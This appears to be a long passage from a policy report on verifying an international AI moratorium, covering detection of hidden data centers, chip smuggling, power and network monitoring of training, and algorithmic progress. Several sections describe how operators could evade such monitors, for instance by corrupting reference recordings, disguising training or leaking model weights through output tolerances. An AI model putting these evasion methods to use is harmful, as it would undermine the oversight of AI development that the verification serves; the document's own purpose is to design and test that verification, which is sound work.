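Gan puts numbers on this idea. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, and the formula from the first section gives

p > 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%.

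In this example, a detection rate of about a third would be enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for.

Under the same payoffs, a country that intends to comply would do better to join than to race, even after paying for enough monitoring to reach the 32% rate, as long as it put the chance of the other side cheating below about 36%. Dodge and Hochberg put that chance close to 100%, so they would be right not to join. Their case therefore depends more on their view of China than on the weakness of the instruments.

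Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind them. The monitoring cost also leaves out what a country loses by exposing its secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that loss would shrink the range of agreements worth signing. Still, Vaynman finds in a 2026 book on arms control that rivals have sometimes chosen intrusive inspections but have also made agreements with very little monitoring.

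An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's example, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. This leaves the other side less time to notice and respond, and after about 19 months adequate monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, should also delay that point by slowing the growth of compute.

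## Whether hidden chips and data centers could be found

Gan's model requires an estimate of how likely cheating is to be detected, and nobody has a good estimate for secret computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a moratorium's checks to fail first on hidden capacity, meaning AI chips that verifiers do not know about. Inspectors can shut down a site they know about, and a handful of factories can stop making new chips, but neither affects chips already running in an unknown building.

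They estimate that searchers could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody is trying to hide them. The chances fall sharply for smaller sites. Searchers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for existing chips once, when the agreement starts.

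How much this gap matters depends on the compute limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in three days but would need eight years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

### Heat, electricity and ordinary buildings

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs a large, steady power supply and equipment to carry the heat away. Searchers can look for both from outside, but they are harder to detect at smaller sites.

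| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Building and cooling | What looks similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | About 2,000 square meters, with arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size, but many industrial sites have a similar power draw |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
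| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary outdoor condensers | Millions of commercial buildings |

The computers in a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in less than half a football field, but they need cooling towers that usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. There are several million smaller buildings, so many of them have towers, and a tower alone would be weak evidence of a hidden data center. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on the type of tower, because a site this size needs tall arrays on the ground, which look different from the small rooftop units on some ordinary buildings.

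A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers, and its chillers are long boxes like those that serve 19% of U.S. commercial floor space. At a site with 100, even the chillers are no clue, because the condensers look like those of the packaged air conditioners on 43% of commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take much sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they also photograph only the outside and need access to the country's airspace.

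Electricity records can also help reveal a data center, because its power use hardly changes at night, while most commercial buildings use much less. A utility would notice a steady 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Power records can shorten the list of possible sites, especially when combined with satellite images, but they rarely identify an AI site on their own. The utility also has to cooperate, which a government running a secret project could prevent.

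### What satellite searches have found

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on one small test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built software to find data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the software found every site above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four misses prove very little, because software that finds half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. If there were ten, software that normally misses one site in ten would still have a 35% chance of finding them all.

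Koopmanschap and Barten also give no rate of false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 candidate buildings, someone would have to check 1,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on only one analysis and that, with more effort, searchers might find smaller sites.

Epoch AI's search for the world's large AI data centers provides much more evidence. Its analysts combine satellite images with news, building permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. They look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. In one case they knew only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it looked like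 those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that the sites it had identified housed 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and is out of date. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that worldwide capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Together, these figures imply that capacity at the sites Epoch AI has identified, mostly through public sources and commercial imagery, has grown roughly eightfold in about a year.

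The other 54% is a poor measure of how much could be hidden, because Epoch AI has never looked for many of the missing sites. It gives priority to the largest ones and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. A 100-megawatt site holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the range that worries Koopmanschap and Barten. Some larger data centers are also hard to identify from outside. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious external cooling fans. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

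The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive appearance. Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometer. At that price, photographing all of China once would cost around $144 million, though the sharpest images can cost more than ten times as much. A government could easily afford this, but it would find it harder to recognize a small data center in the images.

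### A Chinese site seen from space

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of what outsiders can learn about a site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it from the first land clearing in October 2023. The analysts judged that one building was running by June 2025, partly because colored streaks in the satellite image showed that its cooling fans were turning. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. However, construction had begun with an official ceremony, and the local government later announced progress, so the case is weak evidence of what outsiders could learn about a site that China wanted to keep secret.

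The amount of computing a 10-megawatt site can hold depends on its chips. Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis needs only about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A 10-megawatt site would therefore hold roughly 4,800 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips and about 12,000 with those at Colossus 2. A given amount of computing is easier to detect on Huawei's chips because it draws more power, but this advantage disappears if the site uses smuggled Nvidia chips, and it will shrink if Huawei's chips become more efficient.

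A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis that draws on Epoch AI's data treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cataloged more than 500 systems worldwide and estimated that they made up 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity.

### Why an untraced chip may not be hidden

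Verifiers could add up all the chips ever sold and subtract those they can account for, instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

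The count appears to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of its total. The count is also old. If the total was 20.2 million at the end of 2025 and has since grown 2.6-fold, it is now above 50 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very generous, because a cluster that size would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, the most powerful known data center, which draws 946 megawatts. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting anything close to that size, so any hidden chips are more likely to be spread across many smaller sites.

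Most of the untraced chips probably aren't hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups buyers outside the largest companies as "Other", mainly because too little has been published about them. Chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, so a chip can count as sold for weeks or months before it reaches its final owner and is put to use. The total also includes retired chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

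Simple mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract the Nvidia chips at Oracle, one of the best-known cloud companies in the world, from "Other", which had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. That matches Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of all the chips that might be unaccounted for.

Epoch AI records who owns chips but not where they are, so a chip with a known owner may still be missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia then counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, but it shows why verifiers would need to know where chips are as well as who bought them.

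Public estimates are also far too imprecise to rule out a hidden site. To notice that 10,000 chips were missing from 20.2 million, verifiers would have to account for the total to within 0.05%. Most of the uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two-thirds of the estimate to about 1.5 times it. Manufacturers' records of serial numbers could be accurate enough, but outsiders do not have them.

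### What chip smuggling shows

The best real-world evidence on how well chips can be hidden from authorities comes from U.S. export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. One uses indictments and investigative journalism to track chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. These cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from one indictment, in which U.S. prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other method multiplies the estimated number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by how much each one sells. Adjusted for unseen smuggling and false allegations, the median estimates are 530,000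 H100-equivalents from the first method and 700,000 from the second.

The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about what went undetected. For diversion, Epoch AI assumes that investigators have uncovered between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate is near 10%, there are far more smuggled chips than the cases suggest. Most of the allegations also have yet to be proven in court.

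Customs data can reveal smuggling without an informant, because two countries record the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate that $3 billion in chips was smuggled through Malaysia is based on this difference. The difference indicates that something is wrong, but not which building the servers are in.

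Searches of individual documents give more detail but find much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Six news outlets also independently reported large-scale smuggling in 2024, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

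Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a moratorium. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so the authorities have had little reason to stop it. If China joined an agreement and tried to enforce it, the government could order owners to declare their chips, and many probably would. If it wanted to cheat, the smuggled chips would be an obvious place to start, because American records do not show who has them. Many of them may also be in small groups. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and a satellite has almost no chance of recognizing a site that small.

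### Intelligence, employees and money

Intelligence services may be able to find sites by methods that do not appear in public research, so Koopmanschap and Barten's range could be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the U.S. government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing capacity, but its author does not know whether it does.

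Intercepted communications may help less than expected, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the data center, while the traffic in and out is modest and irregular. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. These sensors could be especially useful for underground sites, which satellites cannot see.

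Human sources are probably more important for finding a well-hidden site, and here too, larger projects are easier to find. If each person who knows about a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99% with 500 people and about 39% with 50. These numbers are only illustrative, and the people chosen for a secret project would be more loyal than average. But the effect of size is one reason whistleblower programs are more promising against a large construction project than against a few racks in an existing building.

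Financial records are also more likely to reveal large sites than small ones. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million, enough for banks, auditors or tax authorities to notice if they knew what to look for. A 1-megawatt site would cost about $38 million, which many companies spend without attracting attention. If the owner bought the chips before the agreement, investigators would have to search old sales records instead.

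Most of this evidence can only raise a suspicion, and a government that learned of a possible site from a spy might not want to reveal its source. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, would let both sides see what was in the building. Such inspections would also be the natural way to check ambiguous satellite images, unless false alarms were so common that inspectors could not keep up.

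### A census and blind trials

A full census of AI chips would reduce the uncertainty most. MIRI's register would collect declarations from chip owners. In a full census, every manufacturer, server assembler and cloud company would also report the serial numbers of the chips it had made or sold. Inspectors could then compare the chips produced with the chips declared, count the chips at a random sample of sites, and investigate any difference.

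Most of China's Nvidia-designed AI chips also appear in records outside China, so the factory records and the owners' declarations should be hard to falsify together. Chips that China makes for itself are a bigger problem, since its government could influence both. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but that could still amount to several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

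A census would show how many chips are missing, but not whether searchers could find them. Blind trials could test that. The organizers would choose data centers missing from public databases, with their owners' consent, and tell the searchers only which region to examine. They would include similar-looking buildings without AI chips, so that a team could not do well by reporting every building. Afterwards they would count the sites found, the sites missed and the false alarms.

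The trials would have to be much larger than Clymer's test. Searchers would need to find 29 out of 29 sites of a given size to show with 95% confidence that they can find at least 90% of them. The organizers would have to repeat this for sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, and in more than one country, because buildings and electricity systems differ. They should also run separate trials with sites that an independent team had tried to hide, and publish the detection rates but keep the concealment methods secret. Negotiators could then set a compute limit high enough that a site too small to find could not exceed it within a few years.

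## Whether known data centers could be shown to obey the rules

Inspectors who have found a data center can always ask for its chips to be switched off. If the site is to keep running during a moratorium, they need evidence that it does only permitted work. Researchers published several experiments on this in 2026. The results on single chips are encouraging, but no published test has come close to covering a full rack run by someone determined to cheat.

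### Current measurements on one chip

Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne reported the most direct test in November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson clamped a coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained models or ran them. The coil is outside the chip, so the operator's software cannot alter its readings.

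Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unlike them would count as suspicious. Inspectors could use this method without examples of cheating, which they would need to train a classifier on both permitted and forbidden work. They may also catch tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson had disguised it. Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor for a day, with short bursts of training mixed into declared inference. The model checked a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

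If the bursts were independent trials, catching all 188 would show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 98.4% of such bursts. They all came from one chip on one day, so the evidence is weaker than that. The language model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not tune the disguises to beat this monitor, though a government probably would.

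Earlier studies used classifiers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, also on one H200. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a classifier that had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It detected at least 99% of training under three disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule for that disguise raised the figure to at least 98%.

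In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a chip's own readings of power, temperature and memory use to detect AI training. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest cases. The operator's software could also forge these readings unless the chip had hardware to protect them.

Classifiers trained elsewhere may not transfer well. When Kimpson tried two that Gargiulo and Kulp had released, one classified every window of a permitted task (reading users' prompts) as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows but completely missed one run of hidden training. Inspectors could not have known which error to expect, so they have good reason to record permitted work on the chip they want to monitor. But they then depend on the operator to behave honestly during the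 recording.

### Corrupted recordings

Kimpson's monitor uses one set of reference recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set the threshold above which a window counts as suspicious. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the first set, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. If the operator does so during the second set, the threshold rises, because training scores higher than permitted work, and later training can score below it. In Kimpson's tests, a fairly small share of training in the recordings was enough to hide some runs.

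Inspectors would get no warning, because a monitor blinded in this way also raises no alarms during permitted work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idling out of the first set but included it in the second, the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Leaving idling out of both sets was much easier to notice, because the alarm was then on for 99.97% of the time the chip idled.

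Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings, and they need other evidence, such as recomputation, that the operator is honest about the work being recorded. They can also run known training later to check whether the monitor detects it. This test training has to resemble the hardest cases, because one of the blinded monitors still caught over 99% of ordinary training.

A short recording isn't enough either. References made from about four minutes of permitted work flagged an average of 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would also have to record every new kind of work the operator declares. Kimpson did not test how much effort this would take at a commercial site that serves many models.

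### False alarms from 10,000 units

Suppose that verifiers monitor 10,000 units separately, and that each one behaves like Kimpson's chip. At one false alarm per unit every 8.8 hours, they would get

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour,

or about 27,000 a day. No inspectorate could investigate that many in person. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be entirely harmless. During undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

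The figure of 1,100 is little more than a guess because it is based on a single alarm. If alarms occur at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 an hour across 10,000 units. The chip was idle when that alarm occurred, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm during declared inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it. With so little data, Kimpson could not rule out 6.3 false alarms an hour on a busy chip, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips.

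Any large system would therefore need an inexpensive, automatic second check. For example, each alarm could trigger recomputation of the work the operator had declared for those minutes. If recomputation wrongly failed one honest job in a thousand, the 27,000 daily alarms would leave about 27 cases for inspectors. Inspectors could manage that number, but alarms may not arrive evenly. A software update could set off thousands of monitors on the same morning and also cause errors in the recomputation.

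### One meter for a whole site

Verifiers would face far fewer alarms if they could monitor a whole data center at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Ordinary inference has no such rhythm, because requests keep joining and leaving the queue.

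The software follows the rhythm even if it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so that rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site.

Kimpson and colleagues reduce this number by combining the windows. For each one, they calculate p, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious, and turn it into a score of

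1 / (2√p).

They multiply the scores together as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row would be enough to raise an alarm. A typical honest window, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7, so the product tends to shrink during honest work. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three false alarms. At that rate, inspectors watching 1,000 sites would have one or two false alarms to investigate each day.

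They also tried eight disguises. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. Most of the runs it missed would probably have escaped however long the meter ran. In a small experiment on a real chip, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result, which would discourage a company with a tight budget more than a government with spare chips.

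Power use in real data centers may be less regular than in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference power, and they have not checked it against measurements from a working site. Some permitted work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, may have a rhythm similar to that of training and cause false alarms. Detecting the rhythm also does not show how large a training run is, which verifiers would need to know under any agreement that bans only large runs.

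### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use limits how much computing it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is when the operator does everything possible to weaken it. It measures this with β, the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by the most work the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format (the precision with which the chip stores each number). A β of 1 would mean that hidden work could equal the machine's full capacity in that format, while 0 would rule out any hidden work.

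The meter gives only a total:

energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead.

The verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy each operation uses. On Nvidia A100 chips, an operation in the declared format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. The verifier has to accept any energy reading that the declared work could produce at 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the work actually used 1.10, the difference would be enough to run about two hidden operations for each declared one, at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest energy use measured.

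Hidden work also needs time on the chip. More declared work provides more energy to hide behind but leaves less time to use it. The worst case comes when declared work fills 42% of the machine's capacity. Hidden work can then use the other 58% of the time, possibly in a less precise number format that an A100 processes twice as fast, so

β = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

In the worst case, a power meter could miss hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the number the machine could have done by spending the whole period on declared work. This is an upper bound because it assumes that everything favors the cheater at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 times the machine's full capacity for declared work without using more energy than an honest run. The true worst case is between these two figures, and even the lower one would make a power meter inadequate on its own.

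The bound becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
| --- | --- |
| Total energy use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by recomputing it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the real language-model calculations tested | 0.071 |
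| The chip was active throughout, which narrows the range of possible overhead | 0.059 |

Lowering β to 0.34 requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no reliable way of observing it is ready for use. Without that knowledge, recomputation would leave β at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's chips behave almost exactly like the operator's. With chips from different manufacturers, β might be about 0.54.

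The step to 0.071 depends on the assumption that a cheater wants to do useful calculations. The least demanding operations in the experiment multiplied zeros, which is useless, while the real language-model calculations were about five times as demanding. The assumption is reasonable, but the experiment covered only two versions of one such language-model calculation.

Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out the bound for a whole data center. If 0.059 applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, about 5,900 chips' worth of work could stay hidden. At the training rate used earlier, that much hidden work would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about five days, and 10^27 FLOP in about 13 years. Power meters could therefore do much more to enforce a high limit than a low one.

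### Fingerprinting the traffic

The network-tap design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June would record what goes in and out of a data center instead of what its chips do. It would put taps on every data cable between the site and the outside world. After the site's own equipment decrypts incoming traffic, a device hashes the contents, such as users' requests. It also hashes the model's replies on their way out. The device rewrites technical details such as connection numbers instead of hashing them, and it sends the traffic on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide messages in those details or in the timing.

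Each side can check what the other's processor sends, so neither has to trust it. As with the sealed computers used for recomputation, a splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that the hashes are correct and that nothing else is sent with them. Other splitters let the verifier check that the operator's equipment has not changed the hashes.

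Some of the rewriting requires random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. So each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result because neither knows the other's number when it chooses its own.

So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. But most of the parts already exist. Germany's stock exchange uses similar taps to timestamp trades, and engineers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

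Storage would not be a serious obstacle. One estimate, which uses pessimistic assumptions, is that the hard drives needed to keep a year of output from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site.

The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide information in the small differences in output that recomputation has to tolerate. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Exactly reproducible inference would close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software meant to provide it.

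Taps between chips could detect secret training even if its results never left the building, but Cankaya and colleagues have not yet published their design for such taps.

### When permitted inference helps to train later models

A ban on training alone would be insufficient even if inspectors could always tell training from inference and every operator told the truth. Developers could use permitted inference during the halt to build up material for later training.

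Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. In the inference stage, a model generates many attempts at a set of tasks. In the training stage, the developer uses the scored attempts to adjust the model. The inference stage runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Some systems run the two stages on separate hardware, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes. A data center that handled only the inference stage might look like any other inference site, even though its whole purpose was to improve a model.

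The training can also come much later. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer could let a model spend a lot of compute on mathematical proofs or programs, keep the correct ones, and train the next model on them. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used a version of this idea. It played better when it searched through possible moves than when it chose moves without searching. Its developers trained it to choose the moves found by search without having to search, then repeated the process with the improved program.

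Verification could even make it easier to stockpile such material. Under the network-tap design, the operator has to keep its model's output for as long as the agreement requires, so that inspectors can check it. This archive could later become training data. Negotiators could require the operator to keep it sealed, but verifiers would then have to guard the archive too.

Extra inference can also make an existing model more capable without more training. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats ten times as much inference compute as equivalent to about five times as much training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. This would be very expensive, and many methods of using extra inference stop helping long before that point. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from such effects that governments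 need rules for inference as well as limits on training.

Recomputation can show that an approved model wrote a particular proof, but not whether the proof will go to a customer or into a training set. Better sensors would not solve this problem. An agreement would have to limit how much inference developers may do for their own purposes and let auditors check which outputs they keep. That would be much more intrusive than checking which programs ran.

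### Trials on full racks and clusters

Adversarial trials could settle much of the uncertainty about the instruments. An operator's team would run ordinary work on a full rack, and later on a cluster, and try to hide training at times known only to the organizers. A second team would try to identify when training had occurred, using current sensors, power meters, network taps and recomputation together. The methods need to be tested together because another may easily detect a disguise that defeats one of them, or the same disguise may defeat several at once.

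The trials would have to be fairly large. For inspectors to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 99% of hidden runs, they would need to catch 299 out of 299. To show with the same confidence that each unit averages less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, they would need about 3,000 unit-hours without one. A hundred units would provide that in 30 hours, but the organizers should spread the test over months so that it includes software updates, new models and broken chips. If the false alarm rate stayed below one per 1,000 hours, 10,000 units would average no more than ten false alarms an hour.

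Rahman and Tajdari have already shown on a small scale how such a contest could work. In each of five rounds, they improved first the disguises and then the classifier. They released the code for both and invited other researchers to beat them. But they used machines with at most eight chips. Rahman's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes the next project, which would add external sensors for current, heat and sound to six consumer graphics cards. The listed equipment costs about $13,000. Kimpson and colleagues are planning a test on many chips but do not yet have the hardware.

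A frontier company could remove that obstacle by lending a rack for a few months. American and Chinese experts should both try to break the system, since each government will most trust a system that its own people have failed to break. The organizers should publish every method's failure rate, however high, and share the details of successful attacks with the people trying to fix the weaknesses. If attacks still succeeded after several rounds, negotiators would know that they had to choose a higher compute limit or switch off the chips.

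## Whether progress could continue through research and small-scale computing

A compute limit could lose its effect over time even if inspectors enforced it perfectly, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. They do some of that work on a handful of chips, too few to detect by satellite or power meter. A long moratorium would therefore have to restrict some research as well as computing, and verifiers would need ways to check on people, code and AI systems that do research.

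### How quickly a compute limit weakens

The compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year by a factor r. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it.

Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that r is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft agreement is near the low end of that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and gets values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by weighting some capability levels more than others.

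The estimates vary so much because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. In one extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar scores and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison to a full year would give a 5^12-fold improvement in compute efficiency, or about 244 million-fold.

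To stay equally strict, an agreement must lower its limit on unregistered clusters by the factor r every year. That limit shrinks by a factor F in

ln F / ln r years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | From 16,000 chips to 16 | From 16 chips to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 14 months |
| 50 | 21 months | 9 months |

At Ho's best guess, MIRI's allowance of 16 unregistered H100s would shrink to a single chip in 14 months. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He expects that governments would need some restrictions on research for a halt to last more than a few months. He also thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse.

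Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation lets followers match an existing model with little compute, but it does not by itself let them surpass the best model they can copy. A high r is therefore good evidence that small clusters will soon be able to produce today's capabilities, but weaker evidence that a secret project could pass the frontier.

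### Falling prices

The price of using AI has also fallen, but competition and cheaper chips can lower prices without reducing the number of operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove both effects. It uses prices for open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should already have squeezed profit margins. It then divides the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs. The remaining efficiency gain is around threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

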